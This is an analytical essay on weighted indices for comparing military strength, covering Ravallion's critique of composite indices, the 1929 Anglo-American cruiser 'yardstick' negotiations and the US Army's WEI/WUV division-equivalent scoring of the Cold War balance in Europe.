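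Ravallion's best example is the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, schooling and income. In 2010 the UN Development Programme began multiplying the components instead of adding them, mainly so that a high score on one would no longer make up fully for a low score on another. Ravallion calculated that the new formula valued an extra year of life expectancy at about 50 cents of annual income per person in Zimbabwe and almost $9,000 in the richest countries. Zimbabwe's income was so low that it would have needed a life expectancy of over 150 years to match the score of the next-lowest country.

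The index's producers replied that it was never a complete measure of welfare, so its trade-offs did not express what a life was worth. Ravallion answered that he was only reporting the valuation contained in the formula. The producers' defence may hold for a published ranking, but it would not work for a treaty, because a cap obliges states to act on the formula's trade-offs whether or not anyone believes in them.

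Ravallion wants builders to publish these trade-offs and test their rankings. He also doubts that many composites add anything to a "dashboard", which reports each component separately. He argues that a government can usually act on the components, and that the total may hide a serious weakness in one of them.

Sabina Alkire, who helped create a poverty index that Ravallion criticised, defended it in a reply that Green (2010) published on an Oxfam blog as *The co-creator of the UN's new Multidimensional Poverty Index*. She said that the measure was meaningful in itself and that anyone could break it down into its parts. Alkire and Robles (2016), in *Measuring multidimensional poverty*, add that the alternatives often imply equal weights, which is also a value judgement, but one made "out of the public eye". Some index builders now try to meet Ravallion's objection directly. Shin (2026), in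 *Beyond headcount and human capital*, proposes an index of national productive capacity, states its trade-off as a formula, reports the components beside the total and compares 27 alternative rules.

A dashboard can show which side is stronger overall only when one side is ahead on every component. For A and B, it would only repeat the inventories. Negotiators who set separate ceilings on X and Y still have to decide how many of one to exchange for the other, as in Lippert's imagined trade of four tanks for one aircraft.

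The case for disclosure is strong, but the case for separate indicators depends on their use. Two governments cannot use them to determine whether unlike forces are equal. They do have a real advantage as limits, because neither party can exchange tanks for aircraft at an outdated rate after signing.

### Testing the result

Any source of weights can be disputed, so a builder should find out how much the result depends on them. The OECD handbook distinguishes uncertainty analysis, which shows how much the scores could change when all the doubtful choices are considered together, from sensitivity analysis, which shows which choice causes most of that change. Its checks include dropping components, allowing for errors in the data, filling gaps differently, and changing the scale, the weights and the combining rule.

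A small version for A and B varies both the weight on Y and the rule for combining the parts. The weights on X and Y add up to one, so B, which has 55 on each, always scores 55 overall.

| Weight on Y | A's weighted average | A's geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 76 | 61.7 |
| 0.4 | 68 | 52.5 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 44.7 |
| 0.6 | 52 | 38.1 |

A leads under four of the eight formulas and B under the other four. If both sides found all eight formulas reasonable, the index could not be used to rank A and B.

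Ben-Haim ran a test of this kind on the US Army index. He compared three forces with the same numbers of tanks, attack helicopters and anti-tank weapons but different shares of modern models. The index ranked the modern force first, the mixed force second and the older one last. That order was certain to hold only if every weight was within about 22 per cent of its stated value. This limit assumes the worst case, in which all the errors favour the lower-ranked force. By his figures, errors of about 25 per cent could reverse the ranking, although he suggests it might still be usable if experts disagreed by that much.

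A test of the weights should also look at what the parties will do with the score. The World Bank allocates cheap loans with the help of an index of countries' policies and institutions, in which governance has a weight of 68 per cent. Under the bank's formula, a country whose score is 1 per cent higher gets about 5 per cent more lending per person. Ravallion compared the index with an equally weighted version and estimated that the heavier weight on governance raised lending by at least a fifth for 16 of 77 countries and cut it by at least a fifth for 15. Yet the two versions had a correlation of 0.96, which most builders would take as proof that the weights hardly matter.

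Negotiators should therefore test how the choice of formula affects the number of weapons each side would have to scrap, as well as which side ranks higher. These tests can reveal that an index is fragile, but they will also show each delegation which plausible formula would require it to scrap the fewest weapons, and so which choices are most worth arguing over.

### Four forms of manipulation

The most direct manipulation is to fit the weights to a desired result. One delegation can do this against the other. If the state with the higher total has to cut, A wants a weight above the break-even value of about 1.29 and need only find an expert who will defend 1.5. The two delegations can also do it together. If they have privately agreed to leave their forces as they are, they can adopt the break-even weight so that each government can show its legislature a perfect balance. The cruiser yardstick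 of 1929 raises the suspicion of such joint fitting. Choosing the weights after the deal is a sign of fitting, though honest negotiators may also revise a weight late in the talks.

Selective counting keeps the weights the same but changes which weapons are counted. If 15 of A's X are in storage and the treaty counts only weapons in active units, A's total at equal weights falls from 120 to 105, and B, with 110, has to make the cuts. Every agreement must leave something out, as the CFE Treaty left out naval forces, and a party may have sound reasons for an exclusion that also favours it. The useful test is whether the excluded weapons could quickly return to service or perform the same tasks as those the treaty limits.

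Once the formula is in force, a state can redesign its systems to score low relative to their capability. Chip makers have done this by building AI processors that fall below the thresholds in US export rules. Such redesign is usually legal and may involve little real change. Ravallion recounts how a president told a cabinet minister to improve their country's low position in the World Bank's business ranking. The minister picked the key indicators and raised the ranking markedly with a few simple legislative steps, but admitted that these steps were unlikely to have much effect on the country's development.

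Misreporting means giving false values for the inputs, as when interwar navies understated the tonnage of their ships. A government can also achieve its aim by revising figures it has already declared. Revisions are hard to judge because many are genuine corrections. An evaluation of the same World Bank ranking found 2,200 changes to data posted in 2007, which moved 48 countries by ten places or more. Ravallion cites these changes as evidence of fragile rankings rather than of dishonesty. A treaty can require a state to document and explain every revision, but other parties will often need access to the weapon itself to know whether the new figure is true.

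## The naval yardstick of 1929

American and British officials faced most of these choices when they tried to compare their cruisers in 1929. Many of their telegrams and memoranda survive, so a reader can trace the index from the first request for it to the treaty that left it out, and can redo some of the calculations.

### Tonnage as the first yardstick

In the summer of 1921, while the US government was preparing for the Washington Naval Conference, the Secretary of State asked the Navy's General Board for a "yardstick" by which to limit navies, according to *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones* (Braisted, 1991). The Board chose capital ship tonnage, which it regarded as the ultimate measure of naval power. It proposed a million tons each for Britain and the United States and 600,000 for Japan. The diplomats cut those totals roughly in half but kept the unit, and the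 Washington Treaty of 1922 set the three powers' capital ship tonnage in the ratio 5:5:3.

Even tonnage has to be defined. The treaty used standard displacement, the weight of a ship ready for sea with its crew, guns, ammunition and stores, but without fuel or reserve boiler water. Leaving out fuel suited the United States. Price (1989), in *A Study of the General Board of the U.S. Navy, 1929-1933*, explains that the Board wanted battleships able to sail more than 10,000 nautical miles without refuelling, because the country lacked suitable bases in the Pacific. The oil for such a voyage did not count towards a ship's tonnage, although the larger hull needed to hold it did.

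Governments can agree on a ratio but end up with a different one if they measure their forces differently. In 1927 the British disclosed that they had measured their capital ships in legend tons, a unit of their own, and that the total was about 604,000 standard tons. According to Braisted, the real ratio between the three battle fleets was therefore closer to 6:5:3.

### The deadlock at Geneva

The Washington Treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but set no limit on how many a navy could own. By 1927 the British Empire was building 13 cruisers of the maximum size, Japan was building or planning eight, and the United States had laid down two of the eight Congress had authorised. The three powers met at Geneva that summer to stop the building race.

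The two larger navies wanted different cruisers. The Americans had few overseas bases, so they wanted heavy cruisers, which carried 8-inch guns and could sail a long way. The British had bases around the world but also long trade routes to patrol, so they needed more ships rather than larger ones and favoured light cruisers with 6-inch guns. The American delegation first proposed a ceiling of 250,000 to 300,000 tons for each navy. Admiral Hilary Jones, one of the American delegates, established that the 70 or 75 cruisers the British claimed would come to about 600,000 tons.

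The Americans then raised their offer to 400,000 tons, the highest figure the General Board would accept. Time reported during the conference that the two delegations had agreed on 450,000 as a basis and were still deadlocked. Britain also wanted to divide cruisers into two classes and strictly limit the heavy class, while the Board opposed any division because it might oblige the United States to build small ships it did not want. With 400,000 tons each and no division, the Americans could have built 40 heavy cruisers and the British more than 70 light ones of 5,500 tons. The two governments had no agreed way to judge whether such fleets were equal.

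After the conference failed, Congress expanded the American programme. By February 1929 it stood at 33 cruisers, 23 of them heavy, with a total of just over 300,000 tons.

### A formula to restart the talks

That month Jones suggested at a State Department meeting that a formula might express the value of a light cruiser relative to a 10,000-ton heavy one. In Braisted's account, this seemed to allow the American programme and Britain's existing cruisers to fit under the 300,000-ton ceiling that the Americans had proposed in 1927. Officials therefore had a result in mind before anyone had suggested any weights for the formula.

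Hugh Gibson, the American ambassador to Belgium, announced the idea on 22 April 1929 to a League of Nations commission that was preparing a disarmament conference. He proposed that the powers compare cruisers by equivalent tonnage, adjusted for factors such as age and gun power, but he offered no numbers. Fanning writes that Jones, who had raised no objection in February, privately called the proposal "a mess" because it offered only a method of approach.

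Charles Dawes, the new American ambassador in London, expected a joint commission of naval experts to fail. In a speech that one newspaper reported as *Dawes’ Naval “Yardstick”*, he suggested that each government work separately on a definition of fighting strength. According to Price, Dawes was instructed that Washington would derive a yardstick, try to persuade Britain and Japan to do the same, and then compare the three, looking for one that all could accept. Civilians would run the negotiations, with admirals only advising. Under this plan, the experts would not have to argue over a joint text, and each government could keep its weights private. Braisted reports that the Americans did not show the British the values in their formulas.

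Henry Stimson, the Secretary of State, named displacement, guns and age as the yardstick's components in a telegram of 11 July, which the State Department published as *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Great Britain (Dawes)* (1929). He left out armour, speed and habitability because he thought them "entirely relative to the other factors", and he did not expect any yardstick to be "a mathematical nicety". He also wanted the yardstick to govern limited transfers of tonnage between classes of ship.

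This made some sense, because displacement partly stands in for armour, engines and guns. In a hull of fixed weight, adding armour leaves less weight for engines or guns. But a formula that gives credit for large guns and none for armour favours ships that put their weight into guns. Captain A. H. Van Keuren, a naval constructor, told the American delegation in 1930 that the heavy cruiser was "an artificial type" that had given up protection for speed and 8-inch guns. Stimson's three components could not have measured that weakness.

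In a later telegram that the State Department published under the same title, Stimson took a new 10,000-ton heavy cruiser as the standard. This reduced the technical problem to setting two discounts, one for age and one for gun calibre. He suggested comparing the fleets as they would stand in 1936, with 20 years as the age at which a navy should scrap a cruiser. He also wrote that Washington hoped for a theoretical total of 200,000 to 250,000 tons, and that rough calculations suggested the total would come to about those limits.

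### Two formulas

President Herbert Hoover had asked in June for Jones's opinion. Jones proposed:

E = D × A × G

Here E is battle efficiency, D is displacement in tons, A is a factor for age and G is a factor for gun calibre. A was 1 for a new ship and fell by 0.02 for each year of age, so a 20-year-old ship kept 60 per cent of its value. G was 1 for an 8-inch gun and 0.96 for a 6-inch gun.

The General Board's formula, which it submitted on 1 August, left out the guns:

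E = D × A, where A = 1 − (n − 2)(n + 7)/K

Here *n* is the ship's age in years and K is a constant. Braisted reports that the Board valued a 20-year-old cruiser at half its original worth. Since (20 − 2)(20 + 7) is 486, a K of 972 gives that result.

Take a 7,500-ton cruiser with 6-inch guns that is 13 years old:

Jones: 7,500 × 0.74 × 0.96 = about 5,330 tons

General Board: 7,500 × (1 − 220/972) = about 5,800 tons

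A new heavy cruiser scored 10,000 under both formulas, so it was worth about 1.9 of these older ships by Jones's formula and 1.7 by the Board's. Both formulas multiply the component values for each ship to get its score, then add the ships' scores together.

The two age factors treat old and young ships differently:

| Age in years | Jones | General Board, K = 972 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
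| 10 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 13 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| 15 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 18 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Under the Board's formula, a ship lost about 1 per cent of its original value in its third year and 4.5 per cent in its twentieth. Jones said that cruisers deteriorated faster towards the end of their lives, so the Board's curve matched his opinion better than his own straight line did. The curve also discounted ships older than about 15 years more heavily than the line did, which helped the navy with more of them, probably Britain's, since most British cruisers were already afloat while much of the American fleet existed only as a programme.

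The gun factor, G, was harder to defend. Jones argued that a hand-loaded 6-inch gun could fire fast enough to deliver the same weight of shell as a power-operated 8-inch gun, and that it was just as effective at normal battle ranges. Admiral William Pratt, the commander of the US Fleet, gave the rates as nine shots a minute for the 6-inch gun and three for the 8-inch. If the weight of a shell grows with the cube of its calibre, an 8-inch shell weighs 2.37 times as much as a 6-inch one, so at Pratt's rates the smaller gun delivers about 1.27 times the weight of shell each minute. Lanchester had accepted weight of shot per minute as the measure for similar battleships, and on that measure G should have been above 1.

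Rear Admiral Andrew Long of the General Board had given a congressional committee a very different estimate in November 1928. According to Fanning, Long wrote that a 10,000-ton cruiser with 6-inch guns would have zero chance of beating one of the same size with 8-inch guns. The Board believed that the larger gun performed better at long range. It also judged the 6-inch gun by the one on existing American light cruisers, while Pratt was thinking of a new one that fired faster. G could therefore be almost anything between zero and 1.27, depending on the gun and the distance.

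The value that Jones chose also suited his own side, because the more a light cruiser counted, the fewer of them Britain could keep under an equal limit. Ramsay MacDonald, the British Prime Minister, had the opposite interest and gave the opposite estimate. According to Fanning, he thought one large cruiser equal to between two and a half and four and a half small ones, and once told Dawes that large cruisers were "worth almost an infinity of smaller craft". Each side put a high value on the type that the other preferred, as A and B did in the case where both felt behind. Jones gave technical reasons for 0.96, and nothing in the record proves that he chose it for its effect.

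### The General Board's objections

The Board supplied a formula because the administration had ordered one, but it disliked the idea. According to Price, the Board told Stimson in July 1929 that comparing smaller ships with larger ones was "unsound in principle", since a navy's strength was not just the sum of its ships and depended on the tasks of each class. If Washington had to have a formula, the Board wanted it to include only age and displacement, because adding factors would make it more complex and cause more disagreement about values.

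The argument about tasks is strongest against a formula that equates submarines with battleships, but it still has some force against one that compares ships within a single class. Jones pointed out that parity in warships was not parity in sea power, because Britain had a worldwide system of bases and five times as many large merchant ships that it could convert to cruisers. Neither formula counted the bases or the merchant ships.

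The Board also complained that the age and gun factors were subjective. They were, but plain tonnage is equally subjective, because it sets both factors at 1. Plain tonnage had the practical advantage of letting the Board match the British total ton for ton in its report to Hoover.

### Bargaining without a common formula

In his first offer, on 29 July, MacDonald proposed 18 heavy and 20 light cruisers for the United States, and 15 heavy and 45 light for Britain. If those fleets were equal, three heavy cruisers balanced 25 light ones, or more than eight light cruisers for each heavy one. The British fleet would have come to nearly 376,000 tons, while the Americans hoped for close to 250,000, so Stimson rejected the proposal.

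Gibson advised patience in a letter that Dawes forwarded in *The Ambassador in Great Britain (Dawes) to the Secretary of State*. He thought Prime Minister MacDonald had offered the figures only to start the discussion and did not care about an exact balance because he ruled out a war between the two countries. Gibson added that the yardstick would be easier to apply if Britain first made some concessions on ships. He wanted enough concessions to bring the fleets within the range the formula could handle, though one would expect the formula itself to show how large the concessions should be.

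On 8 August MacDonald reduced his claim from 60 cruisers to 50. The General Board replied that the United States needed 23 heavy cruisers to Britain's 15, but MacDonald would accept only 18 because of Japan. He worried that if the United States had 23, Japan would have 16, one more than Britain. Price attributes this reasoning to the 5:5:3 ratio, but that ratio would have allowed Japan only 14. Sixteen is 70 per cent of 23, the share that Japan wanted. With 18 American ships, the same share came to about 13. The formula compared only two fleets, so it could not take Japan's into account.

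By early September Britain was asking for 50 cruisers totalling 339,000 tons. The United States would have 18 heavy cruisers, its ten existing light cruisers of the *Omaha* class, and 85,500 tons of new light ones. If each *Omaha* displaced 7,050 tons, the usual figure for the class, the American cruisers would total 336,000 tons, almost the same as the British total before any discount. The Board concluded that MacDonald had given up the yardstick, and these figures support that conclusion.

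### The White House meeting of 11 September

Hoover summoned the Board to the White House on 11 September, with Jones, State Department officials and the Secretary of the Navy. Price reconstructs the meeting from a memorandum by the Board's secretary, Captain R. L. Ghormley. Ghormley began by reading the Board's latest report. The Board accepted 339,000 tons as the standard of parity, asked for 21 heavy cruisers and advised against using a yardstick.

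Hoover objected that the Board had not applied the yardstick to its own figures. Jones said the Board believed that MacDonald had abandoned it. Hoover denied this and told Ghormley to do the calculation at once, using age and displacement. Ghormley found that 21 heavy cruisers, the ten *Omahas* and five new light cruisers would equal the 50 British ships. When Hoover asked him to include gun calibre, the number of new light cruisers needed fell from five to four and a half.

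That last step can be checked. If Britain's 15 heavy cruisers came to about 147,000 tons, its light cruisers made up the other 192,000. The American list contained 105,500 tons of light cruisers, about 87,000 fewer. A gun factor of 0.96 takes 4 per cent off both, which lowers the British score by about 3,500 tons more than the American one, or half of a 7,000-ton cruiser.

Hoover then asked whether 21, 10 and 4 were the correct result of the yardstick, and the officers said they were. Admiral Charles Hughes, the Chief of Naval Operations, said that the Board had completed its last study of the cruiser question, and the meeting ended at about 12:15.

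That afternoon the Secretary of the Navy brought the Board a dispatch that Stimson had drafted for London. It said that the Board accepted 21 heavy cruisers, ten *Omahas* and four new light cruisers "as representing parity". The Board members said they had not accepted this. They thought Hoover had asked only whether the formula had been applied correctly.

An officer can confirm that 7,500 × 0.74 × 0.96 is about 5,330 without believing that any ship is worth that number. But Hoover wanted to know what parity was, and none of the admirals who met with him drew this distinction aloud. Braisted gives Hoover's version, in which Jones, Hughes and another admiral confirmed the figures as parity under the yardstick. Hoover wrote to Stimson that he could see no cause for confusion.

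After eight in the evening, while an Under-Secretary of State waited in its rooms, the Board drew up another table and agreed to 21, 10 and 5. The figures included one light cruiser added during the day's dispute, a type the Board did not want. Hughes amended the report and signed it.

The tonnages in Price's account of this report do not add up, as he notes. He lists 21 heavy cruisers, the *Omahas* and 58,500 tons of new light cruisers, with a total of 315,500. He counts each *Omaha* as 7,500 tons, which would make the total 343,500, and he suspects a clerical error. With the *Omahas* at 7,050 tons each, both numbers make sense:

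210,000 + 70,500 + 58,500 = 339,000 tons

210,000 + 70,500 + 35,000 = 315,500 tons

The top line shows exact equality with Britain in plain tonnage. In the bottom line, five new cruisers of 7,000 tons replace the 58,500 tons, as in Ghormley's calculation. Hughes amended the report that night, so one figure most likely comes from the morning version and the other from the evening version.

Other records support the lower total. The New Zealand Herald's *Agreement Not Definite* (1929) reported a week later that the American request for 315,000 tons had surprised Washington, where people had expected 285,000. Time quoted Stimson in 1930 as saying that the summer's talks had cut the difference in cruisers to 24,000 tons, which is 339,000 less 315,000. Fanning writes that Hoover agreed to "ten more *Omahas*", but another ten would have brought the American fleet to about 380,000 tons, so Fanning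 must mean the ten that already existed.

The two governments now disagreed about only three ships. In a telegram that the State Department published, Stimson described the remaining question as whether three American cruisers should be 10,000-ton ships with 8-inch guns or be replaced by about four light cruisers. MacDonald had also suggested arming the three large hulls with 6-inch guns, but the General Board saw no advantage in such a ship. Stimson insisted that 21 heavy cruisers remained the American minimum.

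### What the London Treaty paid for a heavy cruiser

Hoover and Stimson lost interest in the yardstick before the London Naval Conference opened in January 1930. Fanning explains that they feared a technical discussion would drive other countries into bilateral talks and leave the public following an endless series of details. On 3 February the American and British delegates agreed that a yardstick was impossible. The next day Stimson told Jones of its "futility". Jones, who thought he might have invented the yardstick, replied that he had intended it only for specific programmes at a particular time.

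The Americans settled for 18 heavy cruisers. In exchange, according to Braisted, the American plan raised their allowance of new light cruisers from 35,000 to 70,000 tons. They gave up 30,000 tons of heavy cruisers for 35,000 tons of light ones, or 11,667 tons of light cruisers for each heavy cruiser given up.

The treaty contained no formula, only separate ceilings for cruisers with guns above and below 6.1 inches. As commonly printed, they were:

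| | Heavy cruisers (tons) | Light cruisers (tons) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 180,000 | 143,500 | 323,500 |
| Britain | 146,800 | 192,200 | 339,000 |

If the two governments regarded these fleets as equal, the 33,200 extra tons of American heavy cruisers balanced the 48,700 extra tons of British light cruisers. Each ton of heavy cruiser was therefore worth about 1.47 tons of light cruiser, and a 10,000-ton heavy cruiser was worth about 14,700 tons of light cruisers. This is only an inference, since Japan's demands also helped shape the ceilings.

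Another clause stated a rate openly. The United States could build 15 heavy cruisers instead of 18 and receive 15,166 tons of light cruisers for each of the three that it gave up. The odd number has a simple origin:

(339,000 − 150,000 − 143,500)/3 = 15,166.7 tons

The negotiators had evidently set the rate by calculating how much light tonnage would bring the American total up to the British one, then dividing that tonnage by three. The rate was not based on guns, age or any estimate of how the ships would fight.

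The same bargaining thus produced a wide range of prices for one heavy cruiser:

| Source of the rate | Light-cruiser tons for one 10,000-ton heavy cruiser |
|---|---|
| Four light cruisers of 7,000 tons for three heavy ones, September 1929 | 9,333 |
| Jones's gun factor, both ships new | 10,417 |
| The trade at London, early 1930 | 11,667 |
| The difference between the two fleets in the treaty | about 14,700 |
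| The treaty's substitution clause | 15,166 |
| MacDonald's estimate, with small cruisers of 5,500 tons | 13,750 to 24,750 |

The treaty's rates fall inside MacDonald's range and well above Jones's. Jones told the delegation that the British were repeating on a smaller scale what they had tried at Geneva. Every member of the General Board testified against the treaty, but the Senate approved it 58 to 9.

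### Pretext or aid to agreement

A sceptic of the yardstick has plenty of evidence to cite. Jones's formula was attractive because it might fit two existing programmes under one ceiling, and Stimson named the total he wanted before he had any weights. A press report of August 1929, *Reduction of Sea Power*, predicted that officials would reconcile the two sides by giving a "low valuation" to cruisers meant mainly for policing the seas. Braisted adds that Stimson later recalled Jones dismissing the yardstick as camouflage. This is only Stimson's recollection, and he had been arguing with Jones, but it is consistent with the other evidence.

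A formula fitted to a result can still help governments reach it. At Geneva the Americans had wanted a cruiser fleet equal to Britain's in tonnage, so the United States might have had to match whatever the Admiralty claimed for its trade routes. Discounts for age and guns meant that the fleets no longer needed equal tonnage. MacDonald could keep 339,000 tons while Hoover asked for 315,500 and described the two fleets as equal. The change in the Board's report on 11 September shows the size of this effect, with new light cruisers falling by 23,500 tons, from 58,500 to 35,000.

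Most of the movement had other causes. MacDonald came down from 60 cruisers to 50 because his government wanted to save money and did not expect to fight the United States. The Americans came down from 21 heavy cruisers to 18 after listening to Pratt and considering what Japan would ask for. The treaty then gave back part of the 23,500 tons, and would give back the rest if the United States used the substitution clause.

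The evidence favours accepting both readings. Officials chose a formula they expected to produce an agreement, and for a few months it made unequal tonnages easier to discuss. It could do so because the two governments never had to agree on a value for G. The substitution clause implies a gun factor of 10,000/15,166, or about 0.66. If Ghormley had used that figure instead of 0.96, his calculation would have left none of the five new American light cruisers, and the Board would have had even more reason to protest.

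## Scoring armies: division equivalents and the CFE Treaty

During the Cold War, comparing divisions posed the same problem for the US Army as comparing cruisers had for navies. The Warsaw Pact had more divisions than NATO, but NATO's divisions were larger and often had better weapons. Army analysts therefore built an index that expressed any division on either side as a fraction of one American armoured division.

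### Scoring one division

The Army called its method WEI/WUV, for weapon effectiveness indices and weighted unit values. Lussier (1988) describes it in *U.S. Ground Forces and the Conventional Balance in Europe*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office (CBO). Analysts first gave each weapon a score, the WEI, by comparing its firepower, mobility and ability to survive attack with those of a standard weapon in the same class. The standard tank was the American M60A1, with a WEI of 1.00. The M60A3, which had better fire control, scored 1.11, and the new M1A1 scored 1.34.

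The Army then pooled the opinions of military experts to give each class a weight, the WUV, which reflected how much it contributed to a unit's mission. The weights differed between attack and defence. For defensive operations in Europe, tanks had a weight of 94 and rifles 3.7.

To score a division, an analyst multiplies the number of each weapon by its WEI, adds the results within each class, multiplies each class total by its WUV, and adds the classes together. Lussier gives this example, with rounded class totals:

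| Class | Number × WEI | Class total | WUV | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 150 M60A3 × 1.11; 150 M1 × 1.31 | 363 | 94 | 34,122 |
| Attack helicopters | 21 AH-1S × 1.00; 18 AH-64 × 1.77 | 53 | 109 | 5,777 |
| Air defence guns | 24 Vulcan × 1.00 | 24 | 56 | 1,344 |
| Infantry fighting vehicles | 228 Bradley × 1.00 | 228 | 71 | 16,188 |
| Antitank weapons | 150 TOW × 0.79; 240 Dragon × 0.69; 300 LAW × 0.20 | 344 | 73 | 25,112 |
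| Artillery | 72 155mm × 1.02; 12 8-inch × 0.98; 9 rocket launchers × 1.16 | 96 | 99 | 9,504 |
| Mortars | 45 81mm × 0.97; 50 107mm × 1.00 | 94 | 55 | 5,170 |
| Armoured personnel carriers | 500 M113 × 1.00 | 500 | 30 | 15,000 |
| Small arms | 2,000 rifles × 1.00; 295 machine guns × 1.77 | 2,522 | 4 | 10,088 |
| Total | | | | 122,305 |

A US armoured division scored 130,458, so the example comes to:

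122,305/130,458 = 0.94 armoured division equivalents (ADEs)

The choice of reference division changes the number of equivalents but not the ratio between two armies. Davis and colleagues estimated that NATO needed about 27 equivalents to hold a line close to the border in central Europe. The same force came to 34 when they measured it against an average NATO heavy division.

The weights also imply exchange rates that few readers of an ADE total would notice. An M1 tank, at about 123 points, counts as much as two TOW missile launchers, four M113 carriers, eight LAWs (light rocket launchers carried by one soldier), or 31 rifles. The rifle weight in the table seems to have been rounded from 3.7 to 4, which adds about 757 points to the division, as much as six M1 tanks. A difference of that size would matter to a state near a treaty limit, even though a planner could ignore it.

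Replacing the 150 older tanks with M1s would add only 2,820 points, or 0.02 ADE. Lussier estimated that spending $48 billion to modernise American ground forces would lower the ratio of Pact to NATO strength by just 2 per cent. She attributed this partly to the modernisation the Army had already done and partly to American forces making up only half of NATO's. The narrow range of tank scores probably contributed too.

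Lussier accepted that the method ignored training, supply and morale. She also pointed out that anyone who followed it strictly would fill a division with whichever weapon earned the most points for the least money. She thought small errors in the scores would largely cancel out because they affected both sides. Such errors cancel out only if both armies have a similar mix of weapons. Across Europe the Pact had 2.1 times as many tanks as NATO but only 1.2 times as many antitank launchers, so an analyst who overrated tanks relative to antitank weapons would make the Pact look stronger.

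### The balance in the 1980s

Some counts of weapons did put the Pact ahead by more than two to one. Defense Department figures that Lussier used gave the Pact 52,000 tanks to NATO's 24,250, and 42,000 artillery pieces, mortars and rocket launchers to NATO's 18,350. In ADEs the Pact's lead was usually smaller. For a war in central Europe, the Pact could call on 121 divisions and NATO on 72, a ratio of 1.7 to 1. Converted into ADEs, these forces came to 75 and 49, about 1.5 to 1.

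Those totals assume that every division has arrived. Many Soviet divisions had only a fraction of their troops in peacetime, and 25 of NATO's divisions would have had to cross the Atlantic. Lussier therefore calculated the ratio day by day under three sets of assumptions:

| | More favourable to NATO | Middle case | Less favourable to NATO |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO starts to mobilise | at once | 4 days after the Pact | 7 days after the Pact |
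| France takes part | yes | yes | no |
| Poland and Czechoslovakia take part | no | yes | yes |
| Last Soviet divisions arrive | after 90 days | after about 60 days | after 25 days |
| Ratio of Pact to NATO ADEs | below 1.0 for 40 days, never above 1.3 | peaks at 1.9, drops to 1.2, then settles at about 1.6 | peaks at 3.7, stays above 1.7 |

The ratio for the whole region exceeded 2 to 1 only in the case less favourable to NATO, but it could be much higher in a single sector. In the middle case, Lussier assumed two main attacks in the north and one further south. A northern corps then faced a ratio above 3 to 1, while the ratio facing the US V Corps stayed below 1.5 to 1 after the first few days.

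Military doctrine held that an attacker needed an advantage of at least 3 to 1 at the point of attack, and Soviet writers suggested 4 or 5 to 1. Analysts agreed less about how large an advantage across the whole theatre would let an attacker achieve this. The studies Lussier cites concluded that NATO could stop an invasion if it kept the Pact's overall advantage to somewhere between 1.2 and 2.0 to 1. Her middle case falls almost entirely within that range, so it does not show whether NATO was in danger.

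Two years later the estimates had begun to fall. In January 1990 a preliminary paper from the Congressional Budget Office, *Budgetary and Military Effects of a Treaty Limiting Conventional Forces in Europe*, put the Pact's lead on the ground at 20 to 90 per cent, depending on how long both sides had to mobilise. The fuller version, published under the same title in September (Lussier 1990), gave a Pact-to-NATO ratio of 1.6 at full mobilisation. Cuts that Pact governments had already announced would reduce it to 1.3. After those cuts, the Soviet Union fighting without its allies would be level with NATO.

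### Making the balance look good or bad

In 1977 the Congressional Budget Office had devoted a chapter of an earlier study to how analysts could make the balance look good or bad. The figures in Lussier's 1988 study are enough to repeat the exercise:

| What the analyst counts | Pact forces for each NATO unit |
|---|---|
| Tanks, all Europe | 2.1 |
| Divisions for the central region, without France | 2.1 |
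| Divisions for the central region, with France | 1.7 |
| ADEs for the central region, without France | 1.7 |
| ADEs for the central region, with France | 1.5 |
| Active personnel in all services | 1.3 |
| Active ground troops, with France and Spain in NATO's total and only the Pact's central-region forces | 0.96 |
| Divisions already in or next to West Germany | 0.95 |
| Combat aircraft in the central region, ten days after mobilisation | 0.91 |

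None of these ratios is false, but someone could alarm Congress by counting tanks, or by counting divisions without France, which did not take part in NATO's military command. Counting the troops or the divisions already in place would be more reassuring. GAO's *NATO-Warsaw Pact* (1988), a review by Congress's audit agency, reported that experts generally believed the Pact might lack a substantial advantage in manpower if it attacked at short notice, because it had too few forces stationed forward.

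The effect of leaving France out depends on the measure. France's 15 divisions made up about a fifth of NATO's divisions but only 8 per cent of its ADEs, so excluding them raises the ratio by about a quarter in a count of divisions but by less than a tenth in ADEs.

The balance of air forces could vary even more with the method of comparison. Across Europe, the Pact had 1.3 times as many tactical aircraft as NATO, but in the central region, ten days after mobilisation, NATO had slightly more. Scoring the aircraft with a model similar in aim to WEI/WUV raised NATO's lead there to 1.5 to 1. If the analyst also assumed that the Pact would keep its interceptors at home, the lead grew to 1.9 to 1.

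Timing and allies could matter more than any plausible change in the weights. Lussier used the same WEIs and WUVs in all three of her cases, yet on the second day of mobilisation the ratio was below 1.0 in one and above 3.7 in another. She also estimated that ditches and other barriers along the border between the two Germanys might cut the ratio by 20 per cent at the ten-day mark, by delaying the Pact's advance. They would cost between $700 million and $5 billion. The estimate is uncertain, but the effect is ten times that of the $48 billion modernisation programme, and an index that scores only weapons would not count the barriers.

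### Why Mearsheimer, Posen and Epstein disagreed

Academic analysts argued mainly about how to predict the likely course of a war from a ratio of ADEs, and less about the number of ADEs. The political scientist John Mearsheimer defended the 3-to-1 rule as a rough guide to whether an attacker could break through. On that view, NATO could tolerate a moderate disadvantage across the theatre, because its main task was to prevent the Pact from building up a 3-to-1 lead in a few sectors.

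Barry Posen thought a ratio of ground forces left out too much. He built a model in which the front moves according to the size and quality of the forces, their air support and how fast reinforcements arrive. Lippert objects that the model covers only one scenario, a surprise attack along a straight front, and that many of its inputs, including the ADEs, are highly subjective.

Posen's treatment of aircraft shows how far such inputs could differ. According to Lussier, he argued that in five weeks NATO's aircraft could destroy nine Pact ADEs while the Pact's destroyed four of NATO's. William Kaufmann, another analyst, treated NATO's air power as worth two and two-thirds additional ADEs. A Defense Department study of 1979 concluded that NATO aircraft could destroy the equivalent of 17 ADEs in 30 days. Applied to the totals of 75 and 49, these estimates give:

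Kaufmann: 75/(49 + 2.67) = 1.45

Posen: (75 − 9)/(49 − 4) = 1.47

Defense Department: (75 − 17)/49 = 1.18

The comparison is rough because the estimates cover different periods and leave out ground losses. But the Defense Department's figure would lower the ratio from well inside the disputed range (1.2 to 2.0) to just below it.

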